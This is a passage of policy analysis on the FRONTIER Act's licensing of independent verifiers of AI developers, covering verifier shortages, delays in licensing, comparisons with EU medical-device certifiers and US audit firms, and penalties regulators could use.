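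AI verification would start out even more concentrated. Krywko lists finding enough qualified people among the field's unsolved problems, and only one or two teams may specialise in some risks. Under the FRONTIER Act, a very large developer must have a licensed IVO or face daily penalties. The section that imposes this duty gives no extra time to replace an IVO that loses its licence, so the developer would have a strong reason to help its IVO fight revocation. An Under Secretary who expected that fight might avoid finding a breach, because the bill would require revocation once a breach was found, even a fairly minor one.

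Strict entry rules can also delay the whole scheme. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with room for a client, so if no applicant ever gets a licence, the duty never begins. An administration that disliked the law could exploit this by withholding licences. An honest official might also withhold them, because it is hard to conclude that any current plan is adequate to "ensure" acceptable catastrophic risk.

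Europe had a similar problem after the PIP breast implant scandal. The EU made notified bodies, which certify medical devices, requalify under much stricter rules, and their number had fallen from around 80 to 20 when the rules took effect in May 2021. Manufacturers couldn't get certificates in time, so in 2023 the EU gave many existing devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply. The stricter rules may have removed some bad certifiers, but they also led to devices staying on the market for years under old certificates.

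A shortage of verifiers would not justify weakening the entry test. After Sarbanes-Oxley, more than 600 small audit firms left the market, and DeFond and Lennox (2011) found that they tended to be worse auditors than the firms that stayed. Losing verifiers like these does little harm if others can take their clients. An AI regulator could increase the supply by licensing teams for a single risk, such as biological weapons, so that good specialists wouldn't have to build a large firm first. The Government Accountability Office's yearly report on the number and capacity of IVOs would show where the shortages were.

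The regulator also needs penalties it can realistically use, such as fining an IVO, barring the person who signed a bad report, or putting an outside monitor in charge of the IVO's work while it retrains its staff. Andersen's clients could move to another large firm within months, but a developer might have no other IVO to move to, so the government should keep a testing team that can take over temporarily. The same team could carry out the repeat checks the rest of the time. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is the obvious candidate. According to King, the June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for it. The July bill does not rely on the centre, but King still wants Congress to invest heavily in it.
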